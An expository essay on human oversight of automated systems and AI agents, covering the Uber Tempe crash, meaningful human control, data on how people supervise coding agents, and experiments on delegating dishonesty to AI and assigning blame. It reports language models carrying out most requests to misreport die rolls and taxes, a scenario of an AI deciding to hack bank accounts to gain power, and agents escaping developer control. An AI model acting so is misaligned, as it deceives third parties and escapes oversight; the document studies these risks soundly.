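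Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of only watching screens, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Operators also take over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had learned the process by controlling it by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have that experience.

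Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Those who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a machine doesn't have that time.

Watching is difficult too. Experiments on vigilance, which go back to Norman Mackworth's work around 1950, suggested that even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the display for them, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Managers can require operators to log the readings, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

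If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator may also have no good way to tell which of its decisions are wrong. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task", which is too strong for some kinds of work, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A programmer who could not have written a piece of code may still be able to run it and see that it works. But a patient's relatives can't check a treatment plan this way, and even a doctor may need nearly as much expertise to check it as to write it.

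Bainbridge suggested partial remedies. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. Operators could control the process by hand briefly each shift, or practise on a simulator. Machines should also fail obviously, because if a machine keeps compensating for a growing fault, operators may not notice the fault until they can no longer control it. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

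### What eighteen experiments found

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues tested this kind of argument with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They distinguished four stages that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, for example, a machine might point out abnormal symptoms, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or run the pump that delivers a drug. They counted a system as more automated if it covered later stages or did more of the work within a stage.

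The experiments measured performance in different ways, so the researchers converted the results to rankings. For each experiment, they calculated a correlation between the degree of automation and the outcome. A value of +1 means the outcome rose with every increase in automation, −1 means it fell with every increase, and 0 means it had no consistent tendency. They then averaged the correlations.

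| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| People's awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to help while it worked and to hurt when it failed. The researchers called this the lumberjack effect, after the saying about trees, "the higher they are, the farther they fall." The correlations measure the pattern's consistency rather than its size, so −0.34 does not mean that performance fell by a third. The result for workload narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

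The trade-off was sharpest when machines went from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, automation correlated at +0.68 with normal performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. The second figure comes from a handful of experiments at most, but it is worrying for AI agents, which both choose actions and carry them out. The researchers recommended that people keep some part in choosing actions wherever recovery from failure is a serious concern.

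Most of the participants were students, and only three experiments used experts in realistic simulations. Four experiments found no effect on awareness, and in two others people were more aware with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces, because they think complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior*, describe the findings on cars as mixed overall, though they note that some studies found drivers looking away from the road much more often when automation was on.

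### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

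The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for them.

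With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second in such situations, in case the alarm was false and to give the operator time to take over. By then, braking could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had programmed the car not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

Vasquez had been looking down for about five seconds. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

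The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. But according to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. Vasquez had been supervising the car for only about 19 minutes, less than Bainbridge's half hour. Boredom on that one trip is therefore a weak excuse, although she had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Research the NTSB reviewed suggests that people are worse at noticing a system's failures when those failures are rarer.

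The Uber backup driver's phone records showed that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat and she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her.

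Uber had removed other protections before that night. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The Volvo system prevented the collision in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

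About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators per car from two to one, which let it put more cars on the road. A camera filmed the remaining operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. They still caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber had 254 operators at the time of the crash. The real number of violators was probably higher, since supervisors usually checked the recordings only after somebody had reported a problem.

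### The moral crumple zone

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more emphasis on the company. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) quotes him calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority.

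Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. The local county attorney's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the decision about charges to another county. That county's attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote, without explaining why, that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Uber quickly reached a settlement with Herzberg's family. In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) gave her three years of supervised probation and required her to compensate victims for their economic losses.

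The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that a crash was "not a question of if but when" because Uber had sent her out without a second employee.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names the position that Vasquez's lawyer described. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame when an automated system they had limited control over fails, which protects the system's reputation. An Observer column, *Moral crumple zones*, puts the Uber driver in the same position as the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of an Air France airliner that crashed.

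Vasquez fits the description only in part. She had no control over the braking rules or the number of operators, but she did control where she looked, and she was breaking a rule Uber had taught her. If she had watched the road all evening and the car had handed her control one second before the impact, blaming her would have been plainly unjust, because nobody could have done better.

But the legal outcome seems unlikely to reflect how much each side was at fault. Herzberg would probably have survived if either Vasquez had been watching or Uber had kept Volvo's braking system on. Uber knew that some of its operators used their phones, and it had months to respond. It could have made all forty of its cars in Tempe safer, while Vasquez could affect only the one she was in. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, kept Volvo's braking on and installed a camera that sounds a chime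 when a driver looks away for several seconds.

### What would count as control?

A person in the driving seat may have very little control over a machine, and a person far away may have a lot. During debates about autonomous weapons, campaigners began to demand "meaningful human control" to make it clear that having somebody press a button was not enough. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned this phrase into two conditions:

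- **Tracking:** The system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different.
- **Tracing:** People can trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and can appropriately bear moral responsibility for it.

Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. For example, lift doors that reopen when they touch somebody track a good reason to reopen, even though nobody is operating them.

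The Uber car failed the tracking condition. A woman crossing the road is a reason to slow down wherever she crosses, but the software could not treat someone away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian about to cross. Engineers can test for this kind of failure by changing the reason and checking whether the behaviour changes with it. For example, they could put a dummy with a bicycle at a crosswalk on a closed road, then repeat the test with the dummy fifty metres from the crosswalk.

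Tracing is harder to assess. The failure to watch can be traced to Vasquez, who had received three weeks of training and knew what her job was, and the braking rule to engineers who understood it but relied on her to make up for it. To meet the condition properly, Uber would have needed someone with the authority to stop the tests who understood both the software's limits and how badly people monitor machines. At the time, its self-driving division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager.

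The two conditions leave some difficult questions open, including whose reasons count. A late passenger has a reason to want the car to speed up, while a pedestrian has a reason to want it to slow down. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes immediate reasons from more distant ones. A car could respond perfectly to every reason to brake or change lanes but still ignore its owner's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. The conditions also don't settle how much risk is acceptable, the question behind the control gaps that Hindriks and Veluwenkamp describe.

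### Checking a thousand actions

An AI agent can take many more actions than a person can comfortably follow. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes to a company's customer records, and each has a 0.1% chance of being a serious error, independently of the others. The chance of no serious errors is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%.

If an employee reviews every change before it takes effect and catches nine in ten of the serious errors, the chance that a serious error gets through falls to 0.01% per change, and the chance of at least one among the thousand falls to about 9.5% (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). This is a large improvement, but reviewing a thousand changes at 20 seconds each takes more than five and a half hours.

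Few people could stay equally alert for that long, especially if they expected only one serious error in the whole batch. If the employee catches nine in ten errors during the first half hour (90 changes) but only half after that, the chance that at least one error gets through is about 37%. The company would have paid for most of a day's work to remove less than half of the risk.

The company might do better to review fewer changes. Suppose it can identify the 100 changes that could do the most damage, and these contain 90% of the serious errors. Checking only those takes about 33 minutes, so the employee has a reasonable chance of staying alert. If they catch nine in ten of the serious errors in those changes, the chance that at least one serious error gets through is about 17%. But the company has to know which changes are dangerous, which is difficult when a flexible system finds new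 ways to do things.

Real errors also often share a cause. An agent that misunderstands which customers have closed their accounts may make the same mistake fifty times. A reviewer who notices the mistake once can correct all fifty cases, but a reviewer with the same misunderstanding will approve them all.

### How people supervise coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence, from late 2025 and early 2026, about how people supervise AI agents. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They also sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) from the interface through which other companies connect Claude to their own products, but could not link these calls into sessions. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the records, so they had Claude classify them.

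By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working to when it stops, and half of turns were shorter than about 45 seconds.

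Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each action before the agent takes it, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when they see a problem. If this interpretation is right, experienced users supervise much as a good manager does, and they may also avoid the tedium of approving hundreds of harmless commands.

The figures are consistent with this interpretation but don't establish it. The interruption rate doesn't count commands that beginners refuse at the approval stage, although refusing a command also corrects the agent. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and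 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group.

In the companies' data, people supervised less when the work was harder. They were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that experienced users may account for a disproportionate share of complex tasks. These percentages are probably too high, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. But a company may check an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

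This pattern could be sensible or dangerous, depending on what the actions can do. Only 0.8% of the actions in the sample appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, a thousand actions would include about eight irreversible ones, which an employee could check in under three minutes. But somebody would still have to notice errors in the other actions in time to reverse them.

Claude also stopped to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. These questions are useful because they bring in a person when the agent is unsure, without making that person watch all the time. They do not help when the agent is confidently wrong, so Bainbridge's question about who notices a broken alarm applies here too.

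People seem to keep more control over an agent's goals than over its methods. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Users who knew more about their subject got more actions from each prompt and succeeded more often, which suggests that users who let an agent work alone for long stretches are not always neglecting to supervise it.

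None of these figures measures how many serious errors people missed, so we can't tell whether supervision had become weaker or just different. Researchers could find out by hiding known mistakes in an agent's work and counting how many new and experienced users catch. They would have to do this in an experiment, not in everyday use, because Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially makes it fail more often.

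The findings also come from one company, Anthropic, which sells the agent and argues against rules requiring people to approve every action. That argument is reasonable, because constant approval is tiring. But nearly half of the tool calls in the sample were for software engineering, where people can often test the result before using it. The same relaxed supervision could be much riskier in law or medicine, as Anthropic suggests.

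### Setting the limits beforehand

Baum and colleagues think supervisors of AI agents should do more of their work before the agent starts. They imagine a researcher whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour, answering routine messages and declining unimportant requests. She would save hardly any time if she approved each reply, but if she only looked at general patterns once a month, the agent might already have told a journalist about unpublished results.

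They propose that she first write down the agent's rules and values, and when it must stop and ask her. For example, it might have to ask before answering any journalist. Afterwards, she would read the records, look at the agent's reasons for its choices and improve the rules. They think this could make the agent track her more distant reasons, such as her commitment to keeping colleagues' work confidential. In return, she has to answer for what the agent does even when she is not at fault, because she could have taken precautions.

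This makes good use of a person's limited attention, but it can fail. She may forget to mention that a draft paper is confidential, or the agent may interpret "confidential" too narrowly. The agent may also break a rule that it has interpreted correctly, or she may never read the records. The proposal is most reliable for dangers she can foresee, so somebody still needs to be able to step in while the agent is working.

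### Can autonomy give people more control?

Giving a machine more autonomy may also give people more control, as Boddington illustrates by comparing a bullet with an autonomous missile. A person can't control a bullet after firing it, but they can give the missile a more precise goal. Although the missile does more by itself, the person who launches it may have more control over what it hits.

The Uber crash supports this point. Volvo's emergency braking acts without waiting for a person, and in most of the simulations it kept the car from hitting Herzberg. Uber's software waited one second, partly to give a human the chance to take over. During that second, a more autonomous car would probably have been under better control, in the sense that it would have been more likely to do what its designers and operator wanted.

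But precision helps only if the goal is right. A missile given the wrong coordinates will hit the wrong building. The person launching it can check the coordinates first, but someone who asks an agent to "tidy up the customer records" may not know exactly what they want until they see what it has deleted. Emergency braking is a much easier case because its designers can state the goal in advance and test whether the car achieves it.

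## Do people cheat or shift blame when they delegate to a machine?

People sometimes give a machine a vague goal because they would rather not say what they want. A landlord who tells pricing software to maximise profit doesn't have to mention fixing rents with other landlords, and can later say they never asked for it. Psychologists have tested whether delegating to a machine makes people more dishonest, and whether onlookers then blame them less.

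### Ten rolls of a die

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on dishonesty. Participants saw die rolls and reported the numbers, knowing that they would earn one US cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60. The sums are small, but other researchers have found that behaviour in this task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices.

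In the first study, the researchers randomly divided 597 Americans into four groups. The first group reported the rolls themselves, while the other three had to let a program report for them. The second group wrote rules for what the program should report for each number on the die. The third trained the program by choosing one of three sets of example reports, which showed honest reporting, occasional cheating or only sixes. The fourth turned a dial with seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

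About 95% of the people who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who wrote rules, 50% of those who chose training data and 15% of those who used the dial.

In the second study, 801 people faced the same conditions, except that those offered a program could choose to report for themselves. About half used the program, regardless of how they had to instruct it, and they cheated at almost the same rates as in the first study. Since people in the first study had no choice about delegating, the differences in cheating can't be due only to dishonest people preferring to use a program.

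### Cheating without saying so

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the discomfort of cheating, since most people like to think of themselves as honest. Someone who writes a rule to report every 1 as a 6 has to spell out a lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't, because the program works out which numbers to change. Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, said that AI "creates a convenient moral distance between people and their actions".

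The results may overstate how much the dial encouraged cheating, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest. If everyone had chosen a setting at random, about 14% would have counted as honest, very close to the actual figure. But random choices would also have put only 14% of people at "maximize profit". *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, reports that between a third and a half of the dishonest dial users cheated to the fullest extent, or at least 28% of everyone who used the dial. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers that people or their programs reported instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest.

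Vagueness can't explain all of the cheating, though. The rules left no room for it, yet a quarter of the people who wrote them cheated, compared with one in twenty of those who reported for themselves. The researchers had not expected this. Perhaps people find it easier to give one instruction to lie than to lie ten times themselves. The researchers also asked participants about guilt and other moral emotions but found no clear pattern, so the explanation is inferred from which instructions produced more cheating.

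The programs in these two studies were very simple. The program behind the dial picked rolls at random and altered them until they added up to a target total. It had one job and did not learn. So the temptation to cheat doesn't require a flexible system, and seems to depend largely on whether people give the machine steps to follow or a goal to reach.

### Asking in plain English

People usually instruct AI agents in ordinary language, which can be as explicit as a rule or as vague as a dial. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for a human agent and for a language model, and reported rolls themselves. About a quarter of their instructions asked for cheating, judging by the reports they said they wanted. That rate was close to the rate for explicit rules and far below the rate for the dial. There was no good evidence that people asked for more cheating from the model than from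 the human.

This result complicates the idea that machines bring out dishonesty. People could have written vague instructions, but most didn't use the opportunity to cheat. One possible reason is that a dial offers "maximize profit" as a ready-made choice, whereas a person writing a message has to put that goal into words. The comparison is also less secure than those within the first study, because it is between separate groups in separate studies. And some people may have understated their dishonesty, since independent readers thought 40% of the instructions asked for cheating.

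The researchers repeated the exercise with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare it and pay 35% to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted the human agent to declare 85.0% of their income and the machine 82.9%. That difference was statistically significant but small.

Much of the moral distance may therefore come from delegating to anyone. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an older experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, in which people chose human agents to decide how much money to give to somebody else, and tended to choose the agents who would give least. In the paper's own experiment, delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative, which is a counterexample to the worry about machines. In a collective risk dilemma, members of a group must contribute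 enough to a common fund or risk losing what they kept. A person who programs an agent in advance to contribute can't be tempted to hold back halfway through.

### Who carries out a dishonest request?

Köbis and colleagues found a much larger difference between humans and machines in how often they obeyed instructions to cheat. They recruited 975 people to act as agents in the die-roll task and paid them a bonus for each report that matched what the instructor wanted. The agents still complied with only 42% of requests to cheat fully, while GPT-4 complied with 93%. In the tax game, the figures were 26% for people and 61% for GPT-4. Both followed more than 96% of honest instructions.

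If 100 people asked for full cheating in the die-roll task, human agents would carry out about 42 of the requests and GPT-4 about 93. Cheating would more than double even though people were no more willing to ask for it. Delegating to a machine is also cheaper and quicker than hiring someone, so people may delegate more often.

The researchers then tried to stop four models from cheating. Without an added warning, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests to cheat fully in the die-roll task, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. They wrote three warnings: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting. They put each warning either in the system prompt, which a company writes and its users don't see, or at the end of the user's message.

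The ban at the end of the user's message worked best. In the die-roll task, it was the only one of the six combinations that made the three newer models usually refuse, although any of the six was enough for GPT-4. Warnings worked somewhat better in the tax game, where most models were usually honest after any of the three in the user's message. A company could add a ban to every message automatically, but it would have to anticipate each kind of cheating. That is feasible for a program that only files tax returns but much harder for a general agent.

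These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that newer open models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, became more honest when they reasoned before answering. But it studied how models respond to moral dilemmas, and a model that answers those honestly might still cheat when its user tells it to.

### Does a machine make a good excuse?

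People might also delegate because they expect others to punish them less if they do. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, participants could delegate a logic task either to another person or to an algorithm. The algorithm performed as well as the people in the room and had no name, voice or face, so that participants would react to its being a machine and not to differences in skill. The researchers concluded that artificial agents may help people evade punishment.

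In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) found no such advantage for people who had only taken a machine's advice. In their experiment, which used points worth real money, a decision-maker could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offset scheme. Some had first read advice from a person or from GPT-4 that recommended one of the options. A separate group of 633 people could then spend up to 20 of their own points to punish the decision-maker, who lost three points for each one spent.

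People spent an average of 5.41 points punishing a selfish decision-maker who had received no advice. They spent about a fifth less if the decision-maker had been advised to act selfishly, whether the advice came from a human (4.35 points) or from GPT-4 (4.33 points). If the decision-maker had ignored advice to be generous, people punished more, again by about the same amount for both sources.

However, the punishers thought selfish decision-makers were more responsible when they had followed a machine's advice than when they had followed a person's. The conclusion therefore depends on how researchers measure blame. Judgments of responsibility alone would suggest that AI is a worse excuse than a person, while the monetary punishments suggest that it is an equally good one.

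The two experiments may be compatible, since someone who takes advice still makes the final choice, whereas someone who delegates can say that the machine did it.

### When a driver and a car both make mistakes

Cars allow a cleaner comparison because a person and a machine can make the same mistake in the same role. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked Americans about imaginary crashes that each killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to correct errors, and either could be a human or a machine.

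In some stories, the main driver was driving safely until the second driver wrongly took over and hit the pedestrian. Participants mostly blamed the second driver, whether human or machine. In other stories, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both made a mistake.

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives the average ratings for these double mistakes in the first study, which had 786 participants. The ratings run from 0 to 100 and combine blame with causal responsibility.

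| Main driver | Second driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of second driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

Participants assigned a machine 11 to 15 points less blame when it shared control of the car with a human than when it shared control with another machine. They blamed a human about the same amount whether the partner was a human or a machine. This differs slightly from the moral crumple zone, in which a person absorbs blame that belongs to a system.

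The researchers worried that juries would be too lenient towards carmakers, and suggested federal safety standards might be necessary. How worried we should be depends on which of their studies we rely on. Humans scored about 17 points higher than machines in each of the first two studies. The gap fell to about 11 points when the stories looked like newspaper articles, and to 2.6 in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people. This last gap is probably real, but it seems unlikely to decide many trials.

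The Miami jury in the Tesla Autopilot case blamed the driver more than the company, but it ordered Tesla to pay heavy damages, so the case is poor evidence that juries excuse carmakers.

### When an AI agent hacks a bank

Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied autonomy more directly in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. They told about 160 people in Britain and the United States that an AI system had taken money from bank accounts, and they changed how much of the plan came from the system's user. Participants rated the user and the AI separately, again from 0 to 100.

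| What the user asked for | What the AI decided | Blame for user | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, by hacking bank accounts | Neither the goal nor the method | 87 | 47 |
| Money | To hack bank accounts | 50 | 74 |
| Neither money nor hacking | To gain power through money, and to hack bank accounts | 49 | 73 |

The user's blame fell by 37 points when the AI chose the method, but barely changed further when the AI also chose the goal. People seem to have cared most about who decided to commit the crime. They didn't shift a little more blame to the machine with each increase in its autonomy.

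They also judged humans more harshly for the same decision. In another version, the AI told a human to make money and the human chose to hack the accounts. That human received a blame score of about 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same choice.

Another group read about an AI that consisted of two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, this description reduced the user's blame from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing in both versions. Adding a developer who had skipped security tests also reduced the user's blame, even though the user in that version had left the AI unsupervised. The AI's ratings stayed much the same when the developer was added.

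The pattern is different when a person has an official duty to check a machine. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, Liu and Li (2026) gave each of 300 young adults one of three accounts of a bad legal decision. In the first, AI only searched and organised documents. In the second, it recommended a decision that a human reviewer could revise. In the third, it did most of the analysis and the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors.

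On a seven-point scale, participants' ratings of the reviewer's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 4.44 and then to 3.87, while their ratings of the AI's rose from 1.99 to 3.22 and then to 4.76. Here the last increase in autonomy did change the ratings. However, as Liu and Li point out, each increase in the AI's autonomy also left the reviewer with less authority and fewer chances to step in. Participants may have been reacting to this loss of control rather than to the machine's abilities.

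### Blame that the law doesn't recognise

A court can't make an AI system pay, so jurors who blame one have to put that blame somewhere else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested where it goes by asking 199 mock jurors to divide the fault for accidents involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. The jurors could assign fault to the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself. About 36% assigned some to the AI.

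The researchers then explained that an AI system isn't a legal person and asked the jurors to divide the blame again without it. Some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim instead of the company in 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated the shift.

Even a small shift in blame can cost a victim a lot of money. A juror might think the victim and the company are each 45% at fault and the AI 10%, then split the AI's share equally between the other two. The victim would then be 50% at fault, and in some American states a victim who bears half the fault receives nothing. If the juror had assigned the AI's whole share to the company, a victim with a $100,000 loss would have received $55,000.

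So California's rule that defendants can't escape liability by saying the AI acted autonomously may not be enough to make companies bear the AI's share of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims collect all the compensation they are entitled to from any party that carelessly used or deployed generative AI. This would help when jurors shift fault to a user who has no money, but it would not restore the compensation victims lose when jurors shift fault to them.

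### Which judgements are fair?

Researchers disagree about whether people generally blame machines more or less than humans. *The Double Standard of Ownership* notes that people tend to blame artificial agents less, but often blame self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment by Franklin and others in which people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. Awad and Levine, however, found that people blamed the machine less when it and a human both erred. Carro and Lagnado mention a healthcare study in which people blamed humans and machines about equally.

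Some of this disagreement probably arises because the studies make different comparisons. Some compare a driverless car with a human driver in a separate crash, while others compare a human and a machine that share one car. Participants who blame a car may also mean its manufacturer. Awad and Levine found that participants judged the car and the company similarly, and pointed out that people can blame a forest fire without wanting to punish it.

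Even if the experiments all agreed, they would show only how people assign blame, not how they should. *Rethinking personhood and agency* makes this distinction and warns that users may be too quick to shift responsibility onto AI. Carro and Lagnado also say they aim to explain judgements, not recommend them. But we can compare these judgements with the usual conditions for moral responsibility, which are knowledge and control.

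Some reductions in blame are justified. A user who asked an AI to make money, with no reason to expect a crime, knew less than one who told it to hack a bank, so it is reasonable to blame the first user less. It is also reasonable to blame a reviewer less for having few chances to correct a decision, unless the reviewer chose to work that way. But it is hard to justify blaming a user less because a story describes the AI as two components instead of one, since the user's knowledge and control were the same in both stories.

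The people who set the dial to "maximize profit" can't easily claim ignorance either, because the program could earn them more only by reporting numbers that were too high. They never had to tell the program explicitly to lie, but they had nearly as much reason to expect false reports as the people who wrote them in as a rule.

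## When is it better to build a less autonomous system?

A company that wants AI to clean up its customer records can let an agent make the changes or have the system list them for an employee to make. Feng and colleagues think the lowest of their levels of autonomy, at which the agent only helps, suits expert work where a wrong action could have serious consequences, including legal ones. Another reason they give for limiting autonomy is that people learn by doing tasks themselves, so a language student may be better off with a program that doesn't translate everything.

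Other writers argue that nobody should build the most autonomous systems at all, or at least not yet.

### Tools and services

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that developers build very intelligent AI as a tool rather than an agent. He was responding to researchers who feared that a superintelligent system would pursue its goal at humanity's expense. His example, quoted in Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, was Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes that route can change the settings or ignore it.

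Karnofsky pointed out that a tool and an agent can both begin by calculating the action that scores highest on some measure. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely results and the alternatives, while the agent carries out the action. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action. He therefore thought they could run even a very general system in tool mode, where it would be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe".

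Eric Drexler suggested a different kind of limit in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Developers could build many separate services that each do a bounded task with limited time and resources and then stop. One might design circuits and another might test the designs. Together, the services could do as many kinds of work as a general agent without any of them needing long-term goals. Drexler still took worries about agents seriously. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as writing that "their importance is assumed, not debated".

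A tool can still do harm through the people who follow its advice. Gwern notes that a summary may leave out a plan's main drawback, and that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it. Navigation apps already direct traffic through their advice, and thousands of drivers who accept the same short cut can jam it.

The best advice may also be to stop using the system as a tool. *Tools want to become agents* describes a hypothetical tool AI that has to find the best plan for reaching a goal with its controller's resources, which include the AI itself. For example, if a hospital asks how to shorten its waiting lists, the most effective plan might be to let the AI manage the appointments. The AI could recommend this without wanting power, because the recommendation could be correct. The hospital can refuse, but it would have to accept longer waits.

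### Limits on the most autonomous systems

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much the AI model controls what the program does. At the lowest level, the program just prints what the model writes. At the second level, the model chooses between branches of the program. At the third, it chooses which functions to run, and at the fourth, it decides what to do next and when to stop. Up to this level, people have written every function the model can use. At the highest level, the model writes and runs new code, so nobody has listed what it can do.

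Mitchell and colleagues considered how greater autonomy would affect 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They expect some benefits to grow, since a more autonomous agent can save its user more work, but they expect risks to safety, privacy and security to grow too. Developers can stop an agent from communicating with outsiders if they control the code it runs, whereas an agent that writes its own code might open a channel they had not foreseen. Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit in the final step to full autonomy and recommended semi-autonomous systems that people can reliably override.

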